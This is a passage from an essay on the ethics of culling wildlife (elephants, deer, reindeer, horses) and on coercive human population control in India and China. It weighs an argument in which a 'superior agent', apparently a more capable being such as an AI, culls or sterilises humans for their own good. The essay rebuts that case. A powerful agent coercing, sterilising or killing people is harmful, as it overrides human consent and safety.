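Managers now use the vaccine much more widely than when Lötter wrote. Delsink, van Altena and colleagues count 43 reserves using it in *Immunocontraception of the female African savanna elephant (Loxodonta africana) in South Africa*, and want the authorities to consider it for Kruger. Selier and Ferreira are more doubtful. In *Elephants do not respond to hashtags or opinion writers* (Daily Maverick, 2026), they point out that the calves already alive will eat more as they grow. They estimate that even if births only replace deaths, the elephants' total weight could rise by about 25% over a generation.

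They also calculate that stopping a population of 1,000 elephants from growing might take about 230 contraceptive treatments a year, compared with 50 removals by culling or relocation. This is a fair point about cost and disturbance, but they count killing an elephant as one intervention, the same as giving it a contraceptive.

The *National Elephant Heritage Strategy for South Africa* (Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment, 2026) describes culling as a last resort, for when relocation, contraception and giving elephants more space aren't feasible. *A systematic review of the success and unintended consequences of management interventions* (Zungu and Slotow, 2022) gives some support to this order. It covered 183 publications on elephants and found that culling and trophy hunting had the most unintended consequences.

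Much of the recent research suggests that the number of elephants was the wrong thing to manage. From the 1960s to the 1980s Kruger's managers built many artificial waterholes, mainly so that visitors could see animals near roads and camps. Elephants normally spread out when it rains and gather at rivers in the dry season, so most trees have time to recover. With water everywhere, they can stay near their favourite trees all year. Selier found that before the park began closing waterholes in the late 1990s, its elephants spent 75% of their time in the same places in both seasons, compared with an overlap of 0 to 35% in most of Africa. More calves also survived, so for much of the culling period the managers were helping the population grow by providing water while shooting the surplus.

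By the early 2000s they had closed about two-thirds of the waterholes. Selier says that elephants now use the land more variably and that the population grows more slowly, and the African Elephant Specialist Group cites a 2015 park survey that also reported slower growth. But the long-run counts imply that growth rose from about 4% a year between 1995 and 2006 to about 6% between 2006 and 2025. This comparison is uncertain because the latest figure comes from sample surveys and elephants can enter the park from outside.

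Selier says that growth slows because more calves die when they go longer without water and have to walk further to find it. Ecologists prefer closing waterholes to culling because it restores a natural process, and the public may prefer it because nobody shoots the elephants. But for a calf, dying of thirst is probably worse than being shot cleanly. A manager who cared only about the elephants' welfare would have to seriously consider shooting calves, a proposal Lötter rejected, or else keep the waterholes open and vaccinate the cows.

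### The dispute over the private reserves

The same disagreement has resumed on Kruger's border. A group of private reserves took down their fences with the park in 1993, and their elephant population has since grown from about 500 to between 2,000 and 3,000. Artificial waterholes are much closer together in these reserves than in the park, and the reserves have been losing large trees.

Africa Geographic summarises a 2025 survey by Cook, Witkowski and Henley of 170 managers, landowners, tourism workers and visitors there. Of those surveyed, 59% supported closing waterholes and 43% supported contraception. About half agreed that culling would reduce the damage to trees, though someone could agree with that and still oppose culling. Tourism operators worried that closing waterholes would leave visitors with fewer elephants to see.

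In 2026 Espley reported that Richard Napier, who chairs the group of reserves, had told him a new management plan might include culling. According to Espley, Napier gave him no scientific case for it, another official played down the likelihood, and a third said that closing waterholes was difficult because landowners couldn't agree. Espley has a stake in this too, because his business depends on tourists who want to see live elephants. But his main point is a good one, that the reserves would be using water to attract elephants for guests to see and then shooting the elephants because they came.

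Elephant numbers probably do matter at high densities. Espley cites a study of the area that found woody plants changed most where there were more than about three elephants per square kilometre, although waterholes and decades of fencing had made the effect worse, according to the study. Elephants have the least room to move in small fenced reserves. *Ezemvelo seems set on a massive elephant cull in KZN* (Pinnock, 2026) reports that KwaZulu-Natal's wildlife agency told Parliament in June 2026 that it would inevitably have to cull 1,220 elephants in reserves it considered above capacity. *Culling elephants is a last resort* (Klarmann, 2026) asks whether such plans are necessary or result from a failure to use non-lethal methods in time.

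### Who was supposed to gain?

The reasons that officials and defenders have given for the two programmes barely overlap.

| Beneficiary | Budj Bim | Kruger and neighbouring reserves |
|---|---|---|
| The animal killed | An end to pain from burns, and escape from starvation | None in the population culls; an end to pain for elephants caught in snares |
| The rest of its group | Not a stated reason for shooting | A habitat that elephants have not ruined for themselves |
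| Other species | Not a stated reason | Large trees, and the animals that depend on them |
| People | Not a stated reason | Safer villages, undamaged crops and fences, and scenery that visitors like |

Kruger's staff kill some elephants out of mercy. *The 951 elephant deaths in Kruger* (Daily Maverick, 2026), by Howard Hendricks and Ferreira of the park service, describes how elephants step into wire snares that poachers have set for smaller animals. The wire cuts through their leg muscles, and staff put them down. Over six years, staff killed another 207 elephants in places where elephants kept leaving the park and damaging crops and property. Hendricks and Ferreira say none of those killings was part of a plan to reduce the population.

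The mercy killings did not depend on how many animals there were. DEECA's reason for shooting a badly burnt koala would have been just as good if it had been the only koala in the park. In the population culls, by contrast, a healthy elephant could be killed because the annual count was too high. Premise 5 requires a practice in which people kill healthy animals because there are too many of them, and do so for those animals' own good. Neither programme is an example. The closest case is the koalas that had lost their food, but DEECA says it shot them only if they were also injured.

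A better argument is that culling protects the elephants' own habitat, which would benefit the herd. Lötter mentions this, and adds that the survival of the species depends on elephants not wrecking the habitat of others. But he gives much more weight to other species, and Kruger's elephant population has grown for 30 years without the culls that supposedly kept it at a size its habitat could support.

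Fertility control is also done mainly for the sake of others, whether the animal is a spayed cat or an elephant given a contraceptive vaccine. The elephant benefits if someone would otherwise have shot her, but then the people who vaccinate her are protecting her from other people. A more intelligent agent could make sterilisation "good for" humans in the same way, by threatening to cull them otherwise.

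### Seven principles for wildlife control

In 2017 Sara Dubois and colleagues published *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control*, the work of a panel of 20 experts. They proposed that anyone who wants to control wild animals should:

1. first change the human practices that cause the conflict, wherever possible;
2. have evidence that the animals are doing significant harm to people, property, livelihoods, ecosystems or other animals;
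3. set clear and achievable aims, and monitor the results;
4. cause the least possible suffering to the fewest animals;
5. take account of the community's values as well as technical information;
6. make control part of a systematic long-term plan;
7. decide on the specifics of the case, and not because someone has labelled a species a pest or overabundant.

Kruger's old culls do badly by this standard. The managers kept adding waterholes while they shot elephants, and they relied on a fixed population target with little evidence behind it. They monitored elephant numbers closely, but reaching the target didn't save the trees. They did have a long-term plan, until public opposition ended it. The park's present policy is much closer to the principles. Staff have closed most of the waterholes, and Hendricks and Ferreira say staff almost always try helicopters, tracking collars and fence repairs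 before they shoot an elephant that raids crops.

The Budj Bim cull does best on the seventh principle, because assessors looked at each koala. It does worse on monitoring, if officials really recovered so few bodies, and on the community's values, because officials briefed selected groups while most of the public found out afterwards. The second principle hardly applies, because the koalas weren't harming anyone and DEECA shot them for their own sake. The panel wrote its principles for people who want to protect something from animals, which is the purpose of most wildlife control. Only the words "other animals" could cover a herd whose members are starving one another.

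Under the fifth principle, the community whose values count is a human one. Lötter, too, wants managers to consult widely and to give villagers who live beside elephants more say than enthusiasts who live far away, but the elephants have no say. A superior agent that copied this practice would consult others of its own kind, so the principle would give humans little protection.

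## Does reducing numbers leave the rest better off?

Even if a cull does nothing for most of the deer it kills, it could still benefit the herd if the survivors eat better or live longer. Whether they do depends on how births and deaths respond to crowding. Ecologists usually start from the logistic equation, the same model that gave the best herd size for venison:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

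As before, *N* is the number of animals and *K* is the carrying capacity. d*N*/d*t* is the herd's growth in animals per year, and *r* is yearly births minus deaths per animal when the herd is small and food is plentiful. The term in brackets is close to 1 when the herd is far below *K* and falls to 0 when the herd reaches *K*, so growth slows as the herd approaches capacity and then stops.

### A herd of 10,000

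Suppose a range has a capacity of 10,000 deer and *r* is 0.2, so a small herd grows by about 20% a year. The herd has reached 10,000, and a manager who thinks the deer are hungry shoots half of them. At 5,000 the herd grows by 0.2 × 5,000 × (1 − 0.5), or 500 deer a year. To hold it there, the manager has to remove 500 deer every year, or 25,000 over fifty years, on top of the first 5,000. A superior agent that thinned humanity on this model would have to keep killing people for as long as it wanted their numbers low.

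Fertility control could hold the herd at 5,000 without killing any deer. Suppose that at this size the yearly birth rate is 0.25 per head and the death rate is 0.15. The difference of 0.10 produces the 500 extra deer. The birth rate has to fall to 0.15 to match deaths, so about 40% of females must be infertile at any time. Getting the herd down to 5,000 is harder. If 15% of the herd die each year, halving it takes more than four years even if no female gives birth, and the deer may go hungry in the meantime.

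The equation gives only the gap between births and deaths, so it doesn't determine how badly off the deer are at capacity. Crowded females might conceive less often, so that the herd levels off with few deer starving. Or births might continue as before while more deer die, many of them from hunger. The table compares these two extremes with the two kinds of control.

| Herd | Births a year | Natural deaths a year | Deer shot a year | Average life |
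|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, crowding lowers births | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 6.7 years |
| 10,000, crowding raises deaths | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 4 years |
| 5,000, held by culling | 1,250 | 750 | 500 | 4 years |
| 5,000, held by fertility control | 750 | 750 | 0 | 6.7 years |

Culling doesn't lengthen the average life in either comparison. In a herd of constant size with no migration, the average life equals the size of the herd divided by the number of births a year. Culling could therefore lengthen it only if each deer in a thinned herd had fewer young than in a crowded one, and deer in thinned herds tend to have more. At most, culling here offers deer a better-fed life and a quicker death. That may be a real gain if crowding mainly kills deer, but if it mainly lowers births, culling shortens lives when there is no famine to relieve.

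### What the equation leaves out

A herd that follows the logistic equation and starts below capacity never exceeds that capacity, so the equation can't produce the overshoot and famine that people cite to justify culling. Ecologists produce an overshoot by adding a delay, so that growth depends on how crowded the range was some time ago. With *r* at 0.2, the herd overshoots if the delay is longer than about two years, and swings between boom and bust indefinitely if it is longer than about eight. Such delays are plausible because overgrazed plants take time to recover, and because underfed mothers have smaller young, which can stay small for much of their lives.

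The equation also treats all animals alike, whatever their age or sex. Male and female moose live apart for much of the year, so a female competes for food mainly with other females and their young. Bowyer, Miller and Person (2026), in *Tradeoffs Among Predator Control, Moose Harvests, and Trophy Antlers*, conclude that shooting males, which make up most of the moose killed by Alaska's hunters, therefore has little effect on how many calves a population produces. *A 17-Year Study of the Response of Populations to Different Patterns* found something similar among sika deer in 47 areas of southern Japan. Females and fawns made up 32% to 63% of the deer killed, and numbers fell where that share was high and rose where it was low. Culling mostly males may therefore do little to relieve hunger among females.

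Animals from elsewhere can also replace those that are culled. *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling*, a 2020 review, describes a cull of deer mice meant to control a virus. Mice from several kilometres away replaced the whole culled population within two weeks. The survivors of such a cull gain almost nothing, because the newcomers eat the food it frees.

### Why thinned herds breed faster

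A population may respond to losses by producing or raising more young, which ecologists call compensatory reproduction. Bowyer and colleagues describe this in moose, deer and similar animals. When fewer animals share the food, each female eats better, so she is more likely to become pregnant, may first breed at a younger age, and in some species has larger litters. Her young are heavier at birth and more of them survive. The effect is strongest when the population was close to the number its habitat can support, a level at which malnutrition can be a leading cause of death.

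These findings are the best evidence that culling can help survivors. A herd whose females start breeding earlier and lose fewer calves is almost certainly less hungry than before. But researchers have mostly measured what matters to hunters, such as body weight, antlers and the number of calves, and these are only a rough guide to how much animals suffer. The benefit also fades, because the extra calves soon eat the food the cull made available. If the manager keeps culling to prevent this, the herd stays well fed, but more of its members are shot.

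Managers can limit the rebound by choosing when to cull. The 2020 review suggests culling just after the young are born instead of shortly before the breeding season. That may suit disease control, but newborn mammals need their mothers, so it could also be the cruellest time to cull.

### Vaccinated horses and untreated neighbours

The best recent evidence on fertility control comes from wild horses. In *Effects of Porcine Zona Pellucida Immunocontraception on Mare Body Condition*, Rutberg and Grams (2024) followed more than 500 mares in two herds, in Utah and Colorado, for up to eight years. Some received PZP, the pig-protein vaccine that reserves also use on elephants. Observers scored the mares' body condition on a five-point scale in late spring and late summer. In every year, at both sites, mares without foals improved more between those seasons than mares with foals. After accounting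 for this difference, the researchers found no separate effect of the vaccine on condition.

Vaccinated mares that did have foals tended to have them later in the year. This was already a concern because *Immunocontraception in Wild Horses (Equus caballus) Extends Reproductive Cycling* (Nuñez, Adelman and Rubenstein, 2010) had reported that foaling on an island off North Carolina spread over more of the year once managers began using PZP. A foal born late may still be small and weak when its first winter comes. But only 45 of the 1,207 foals that Rutberg and Grams recorded died in their first year, and foals of vaccinated mares were no more likely to die than the others.

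The case that the vaccine is for the mare's own good is therefore stronger than the case that spaying is for a cat's. Boonin found that cats cope fairly easily with pregnancy, whereas a mare visibly loses condition when she nurses a foal on poor rangeland. However, *Wildlife fertility control* counts the loss of mothering as a welfare harm of every method, at least in species that care for their young. There may be social harms too. Nuñez, Adelman and colleagues (2017) report in *Lingering effects of contraception management on feral mare (Equus caballus) fertility* that treated mares were less likely to stay with their band's stallion, and that some effects on fertility persisted after the programme stopped.

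Contraceptive vaccination can also reduce births across a large population. Volunteers have been darting mares on Nevada's Virginia Range, where about 3,500 horses share some 1,200 square kilometres. *Immunocontraceptive Efficacy of Native Porcine Zona Pellucida (pZP) Treatment* (Schulman, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the volunteers reached more than 70% of the mares within four years, and that foaling fell by 58%. Keeping this up took about one vaccination per mare per year. Two of its authors work for the American Wild Horse Campaign, which runs the programme. The study mainly measured births, which can fall without the remaining horses being any better fed.

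For a herd to benefit as a whole, untreated animals have to gain as well. Eckerström Liedholm, Hecht and Elliott (2024), in *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception*, argue that we should expect this, because when fewer animals share the same food, there is more for each. This is a good theoretical reason, but there is little direct evidence. *Wildlife contraception and welfare*, published by their employer, Wild Animal Initiative, acknowledges that the evidence on contraception and welfare is inconclusive and that nobody has used wildlife contraceptives with the aim of relieving scarcity.

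A comparison of two island herds suggests that horses live longer when fewer are born, as in the worked example. Canadian law has protected the horses of Sable Island, off Nova Scotia, since 1961, and people may not feed, treat or remove them. Gamborg, Palmer and colleagues report in *What do we owe feral animals?* (2026) that about 12% die in an average winter, many of them foals and yearlings, and that more than twice that share died in 2023. Females live 4.5 years on average and males 6. On Assateague Island in Maryland, where managers have used the contraceptive vaccine PZP since 1988, horses live about 10 years. But Sable's horses also wear down their teeth on sandy grass, carry heavy loads of parasites and suffer from some inbreeding, so the vaccine can't account for the whole difference.

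Fewer births may not even mean fewer animals. *Managing free-roaming domestic dog populations using surgical sterilisation*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested a single round of surgery on 58% to 66% of the females in each treated area. There were fewer puppies and nursing mothers afterwards, but two years later the researchers detected no change in the number of adult dogs. They suspect that dogs moving in and out of the areas hid any effect. For white-tailed deer around Washington, D.C., *Forecasting the Effects of Fertility Control on Overabundant Ungulates* (2015) found that culling first and then using contraceptives would take less effort than either method alone, but that deer moving in from outside might make the low numbers impossible to maintain.

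### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The reindeer of St Matthew, a remote island in the Bering Sea, are the most famous example of animals outgrowing their food. The US Coast Guard put 29 of them there in August 1944 as emergency food for 19 men at a radio station, but the men left without shooting any. The island had no wolves and plenty of lichen. The biologist David Klein estimated that there were 1,350 reindeer in 1957 and counted 6,000 in 1963. When he returned in 1966, he found skeletons all over the tundra and only 42 living reindeer, including one male that probably couldn't breed. According to USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer*, the last female died in 1981.

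The reindeer case seems to fit the argument's first two premises closely. The reindeer multiplied, stripped the lichen and starved, and a manager might have saved the rest by shooting a few hundred a year. Klein wrote that food, interacting with climate, was the main control on the population.

Miller, Barry and Calvert rechecked Klein's data in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005) and attributed the crash to the weather. Klein had reported a fall from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which suggested that hunger was already reducing births. Miller and his colleagues found that the 75 came from a small, unrepresentative sample, and that better data gave about 60 in both years. The herd grew by 28% a year until the crash, then lost 99% of its members in what was probably a single winter. A herd running out of food should have had fewer calves each year and declined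 over several years.

They also showed that a herd can crash without being crowded. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, 83% of the caribou died in the winter of 1996–97, although there had been only 0.03 animals per square kilometre beforehand. St Matthew in 1963 was about 600 times as crowded. They argue that in both places snow and ice covered the food for so long that the amount of food and the number of animals hardly mattered.

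Klein later returned to the question with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes how they reconstructed the winter of 1963–64 from the records of a distant weather station. They found record snow, near-constant windstorms in February and March, and a wind chill of −71.5°F (about −57°C). But they thought the reindeer had been under stress before that winter, with little lichen left to dig for.

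Everyone agrees that the weather was terrible, so the dispute is about how much crowding added to the deaths. Summer calf counts can't settle it. The reindeer had lost weight since 1957, though only down to the weight of mainland herds, and nobody measured their condition as they went into the winter. Bowyer and colleagues argue that, for such animals generally, hunger makes a hard winter deadlier, but some winters kill animals in any condition. Miller and colleagues accept that lack of food would eventually have reduced the herd, but doubt that this would have happened soon or killed nearly so many.

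Suppose a manager had shot 3,000 of the reindeer in the autumn of 1963. If crowding was the decisive cause of the starvation, many of the others might have found enough food to survive. If Miller and colleagues are right, almost all of the other 3,000 would have starved anyway. The manager could then have reported that half as many reindeer starved, even though the cull had not saved any of the reindeer it spared.

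### The Kaibab deer

In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt made the Kaibab Plateau, on the north rim of the Grand Canyon, part of a game preserve. Government trappers killed the last wolves there and thousands of mountain lions, coyotes and bobcats. In the version that textbooks repeated for generations, the mule deer then increased from 4,000 to 100,000 by 1924 and ate almost everything they could reach, and 60% of them died over two winters. Aldo Leopold, a founder of American wildlife management, used the Kaibab as his main warning against exterminating predators. He had changed his mind since 1920, when he told a conference that the last wolf or lion in New Mexico had to be caught.

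The ecologist Graeme Caughley re-examined the figures in 1970. *Kaibab Plateau deer disaster* (Botzler, 2020) explains that estimates of the herd's peak ranged from 30,000 to 100,000, none from a proper survey. The 60% loss came from one visitor, who thought the herd had fallen from 50,000 to 20,000, and later writers applied that percentage to the figure of 100,000. The forest supervisor, the only person who had made regular estimates, put the herd at about 30,000 throughout the years of the supposed crash. Sheep and cattle had also been disappearing from the plateau, leaving more food for deer, so it was unclear how much the missing predators mattered. Many textbooks dropped the story.

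Tree rings later provided better evidence. In *Bringing back the Kaibab deer story*, Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2004) reasoned that if deer had overrun the plateau, they would have eaten most of the young aspens of the 1920s. The team found only about a tenth as many surviving aspens from that decade as they would otherwise have expected. They concluded that the evidence fits the classic account of predators limiting deer, although some uncertainty remains about causes.

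So the deer probably did become too numerous for their food, and some starved. Nobody knows how many, and the aspens are evidence only of what the deer ate. The people who might have offered to cull the herd for its own good had helped to cause the problem by killing its predators, much as Kruger's managers did by digging waterholes. Alaska still kills wolves and bears to produce more moose. Bowyer and colleagues found no clear evidence, over 40 years in the south-central part of the state, that hunters had killed more moose as a result, and they warn that if predator control did produce a dense population, the moose would be short of food.

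### What a manager has to know first

To claim that a cull spares suffering, a manager has to know what would have happened without it, and that is often very uncertain. The Washington study forecast that without intervention the deer population could shrink by as much as 18% a year or grow by as much as 16%, with a central estimate of a slight decline. A manager there could have shot thousands of deer to prevent growth that would not have happened anyway.

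A correct forecast of starvation doesn't by itself justify a cull. In the worked example, the manager shoots 5,000 deer every ten years to hold the herd at half its capacity. If one terrible winter in that decade would have starved 3,000 of an uncontrolled herd of 10,000, the manager has killed more deer than the winter would have, and the smaller herd may lose some to that winter too. The cull could still reduce suffering if starving is much worse than being shot. To show that it does, the manager also needs to know how many deer the marksmen wound, how many fawns lose their mothers, and how much better the survivors eat in ordinary years.

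The case for culling is strongest when a closed population is already short of food, the manager removes mainly females, and there is no time for a slower method. The last condition is hard for the superior agent to meet. It expects famine within a few generations, so it has decades to act, and in that time preventing births can achieve what killing would. Premise 3 requires the agent's method to do less harm than any alternative, which a cull could hardly do when there is so much time.

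## Do humans fit the argument, and what has forced population control done to them?

Unlike the reindeer of St Matthew, which could not grow more lichen, people can grow more food, bring it from places that have plenty, and choose to have fewer children. Even so, many educated people in the 1960s believed that humans would outgrow their resources, in line with the argument's first premise. Several governments that wanted fewer births later sterilised millions of people or fitted them with contraceptives, often without their consent. Those programmes are the closest humans have come to the treatment the superior agent is considering.

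### Paul Ehrlich's famine

In *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) wrote that "The battle to feed all of humanity is over". He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve whatever anyone did, including at least ten million a year in the 1970s, most of them children. According to Cambridge Blog (2017), the first edition predicted the disaster for the 1970s, and later editions changed this to the 1980s.

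His reasoning was mostly arithmetic. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, because the added people have children too. If a country doubles in 25 years, as Brazil was then on course to do, it needs twice as much food and twice as many roads and doctors just to stay as poor as it was. Ehrlich knew that birth rates in rich countries had fallen as they industrialised, which demographers call the demographic transition, but he saw "no sign" of it in poor countries. He compared people who celebrated small drops in the birth rate to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below in December and expects spring.

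The population more than doubled, from about 3.7 billion in 1970 to 8.2 billion in 2024, but the famines Ehrlich predicted mostly didn't happen. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths between 1970 and 2022 at fewer than 9 million, compared with about 130 million in the century before. So famines killed fewer people in half a century than he had expected to starve in a single year. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since famine deaths exclude children who die of ordinary undernutrition. But he also said that nothing could prevent a large rise in the world's death rate, when in fact the rate fell.

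Ehrlich later told Publishers Weekly that the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops, had been "more successful than we expected". But Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009), in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, maintained that the original book's basic message had become even more important.

Human famines also have different causes from reindeer famines. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) explains that a failed harvest now rarely kills many people unless a war or an abusive government keeps food from reaching them. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although there was about as much food per person as before. The deadliest famine in the World Peace Foundation's record killed around 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961. During the Great Leap Forward, the government forced farmers into communes and took their grain, and people starved because it was sure it knew better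 than they did how to farm. The foundation also warns that famine deaths have recently risen again, with a severe famine in Sudan during its civil war.

### Fewer births without a manager

The United Nations expects the human population to stop growing on its own. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight decline by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28% of the world's people. The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship in October 2026, and Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2024) lists its next expected update for July 2027.

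The reason is that women are having far fewer children. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) gives a world average of 2.2 births per woman, compared with about 5 in the 1960s. Where few people die young, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Of 237 countries and areas, 131 are now below that level, including Brazil and India. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports that these 131 contain 68% of the world's people. The world's population is still growing because past growth left many young adults, who will have children even if each has only one or two.

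Some economists think the UN is too slow to recognise the decline. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who believe global fertility is probably already below replacement. They find that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the people Ehrlich thought would keep having large families. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects.

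These are forecasts too, and Ehrlich's record is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of them. But a superior agent looking at the same evidence would have little reason to expect humans to breed until they starve. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1, an agent that wanted humans to survive might eventually have to encourage them to have children.

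### Impact = population × affluence × technology

The first premise is more plausible as a claim about consumption. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that fishing fleets were overfishing more than a third of the marine stocks it assesses. That year, researchers led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research judged that people had crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", estimated safe limits for things like climate change, species loss and fertiliser pollution.

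Another common measure is the ecological footprint, which compares the land and sea area that people's consumption requires with the area available. The Global Footprint Network estimates that people use the equivalent of about 1.8 Earths. Most of the excess is carbon dioxide, which the method converts into the area of forest needed to absorb it. Linus Blomqvist and colleagues argued in *Does the Shoe Fit?* (2013) that without carbon the measure shows almost no global overshoot. The figure of 1.8 Earths is therefore mainly evidence that people burn too much coal, oil and gas, not that the human population, like a herd far above its carrying capacity, is nearly twice what the planet can feed.

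Ehrlich himself helped to devise the standard way of separating these causes. Sessions (2006), in *Wildness, Cyborgs, and Our Ecological Future*, credits him and the physicist John Holdren with the identity

*I* = *P* × *A* × *T*

where *I* is environmental impact, *P* is population, *A* is affluence (what the average person consumes or produces) and *T* is technology (the impact of each unit of that consumption or production). For carbon dioxide, the units are people, dollars per person and kilograms per dollar. The people and the dollars cancel, leaving kilograms. The equation is therefore true by definition, and anyone who halves one term while the others stay the same halves the total. The first row of this table uses round numbers close to today's.

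| | People | Output per person | CO₂ per dollar | CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 billion | $12,000 | 0.4 kg | 38 billion tonnes |
| Half the people | 4 billion | $12,000 | 0.4 kg | 19 billion tonnes |
| Half the output | 8 billion | $6,000 | 0.4 kg | 19 billion tonnes |
| Cleaner technology | 8 billion | $12,000 | 0.2 kg | 19 billion tonnes |

The three routes to 19 billion tonnes differ greatly in how much they harm people and how long they take. Unless people are killed, population is the slowest to change. Half the people alive are younger than about 31, and most of them will live well into their seventies, so halving the population would take roughly 45 years even if nobody had another child. Britain roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2023 while its population grew by about ten million, although part of that cut came from importing goods made in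 other countries.

The identity can mislead because it treats its terms as independent, whereas people who grow richer tend to have fewer children and consume more. It also uses averages, which hide how much emissions differ between people. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the tenth of people who emit the most cause nearly half of all emissions, while the poorer half of humanity causes about an eighth. Sterilising a subsistence farmer reduces *P* as much as sterilising a banker, but reduces emissions much less.

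This weakens premise 3, the claim that no alternative would do less harm, because the superior agent would have to show that reducing the other two terms would do at least as much harm. A being that is to humans as humans are to deer should be very good at technology, and could presumably show people how to make cheap clean energy. Deer managers have no equivalent option, because they can't teach deer to farm.

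### India's Emergency

India's government had promoted family planning since the 1950s and paid people to accept sterilisation. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes. The aim was to reduce poverty by slowing population growth. The health minister, Karan Singh, had told a UN conference in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive, but in 1976 he announced that India could no longer wait for education and economic growth to bring births down.

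The central government set sterilisation targets for the states, and state governments passed them down to district officials, policemen and schoolteachers. Some teachers lost their pay if they didn't bring in enough people. In Delhi, officials demolished families' homes, then asked the families for a sterilisation certificate before giving them a new plot. In November 1976, police surrounded the village of Uttawar, south of Delhi, and took away hundreds of men. Doctors then sterilised many of them.

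The Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, counted about 10.8 million sterilisations over two years, against targets of 6.8 million. Some 8 million took place in the second year, and about three quarters of those were vasectomies. Many of the people sterilised would have agreed without pressure, but nobody knows how many. The commission also recorded 1,774 deaths attributed to the operations and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

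Foreign admirers had called for forced sterilisation. Demsas recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) that Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who had enough children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments. In his book, Ehrlich called this "coercion in a good cause".

The effect on births was small. India's birth rate fell from about 34 per thousand people in 1976 to 33 in 1977, but was back at about 34 by 1981. Many of the men sterilised already had several children, so each operation might have prevented an average of 1.5 births. At that rate, the millions of operations would have prevented roughly 16 million births, or 1.6 million a year over a decade, in a country where more than 20 million babies were born each year. Some of the couples would have stopped having children anyway. The campaign also discredited the voluntary programme.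 Voters removed Indira Gandhi from office in March 1977, and fewer than a million people were sterilised in the following year.

Indian men have mostly avoided vasectomy since the Emergency, and the programme shifted to women, for whom sterilisation is riskier. In 2014 more than a dozen women died after operations at sterilisation camps in the state of Chhattisgarh, where one surgeon had operated on 83 women in a few hours. India's fertility fell below replacement four decades after the Emergency, without a second one.

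### China's one-child policy

China began its main campaign in the early 1970s under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", which meant marrying later, waiting longer between children and having fewer of them. Births fell from 5.8 per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979. The government decided that this was not enough, and from 1980 it asked couples to have only one child. It wanted to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000 so that economic growth would make people richer instead of merely feeding more of them.

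Song Jian, one of the policy's designers, closely resembles the superior agent of the argument. Susan Greenhalgh describes in *Just One Child* (2008) how Song, a missile scientist, applied the mathematics of guidance systems to population. He calculated that China's ideal population a century later was between 650 and 700 million, and that the way to reach it was one child per couple. His work impressed officials, few of whom could check it. He had treated births as something for engineers to control, and paid little attention to what villagers would do when told to stop at one daughter.

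Rural couples resisted China's one-child policy, and from 1984 most provinces let them have a second child if the first was a girl. Enforcement varied widely. Officials fined parents, dismissed state employees and required women to have coils fitted after one birth or be sterilised after two. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, an unknown share of them forced. That same year the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme. As late as 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy because her family hadn't paid a fine.

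The policy also harmed children. Many parents who could have only one or two children wanted a son and used ultrasound and abortion to make sure they had one. In the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal figure of about 105. South Korea had a similar though smaller imbalance around 1990 without any such policy, so the preference for sons was the underlying cause, but the limit on births made the imbalance worse. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them children born outside the rules, who had trouble going to school or seeing a doctor.

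Chinese officials have long said that birth control prevented 400 million births. The estimate assumes that the high birth rate of 1970 would have declined only slowly without the government's campaigns. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong dispute the estimate in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). About 70% of the fall in fertility between 1970 and 2000 happened before the one-child policy began, and fertility also fell quickly in other countries that were growing richer. They add that the campaign of the 1970s was itself coercive, so its success is not evidence that voluntary methods work.

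Daniel Goodkind defended the official figure in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017). He compared China with countries that had similar fertility in 1970, and estimated that its population in 2015 was 360 to 520 million smaller than it would have been without any restrictions. The low end comes from a comparison with Vietnam, which had a two-child policy. But his estimate covers all birth restrictions since the early 1970s, and much of the dispute is about how much the one-child rule added.

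Stuart Gietel-Basten, Xuehui Han and Yuan Cheng tested that effect in 2019. They built a "synthetic China", a weighted mixture of other countries whose fertility had followed China's before the campaigns, and compared its later fertility with China's. They found that the earlier campaign had a large effect but the one-child policy added little. The result has a serious weakness, because it depends on whether any mixture of countries can stand in for China. Still, it fits the timing of the decline better than the official account does. Most likely, pressure sped up the fall in fertility in the 1970s, and the harsher policy caused a great deal of suffering for a much smaller further reduction.

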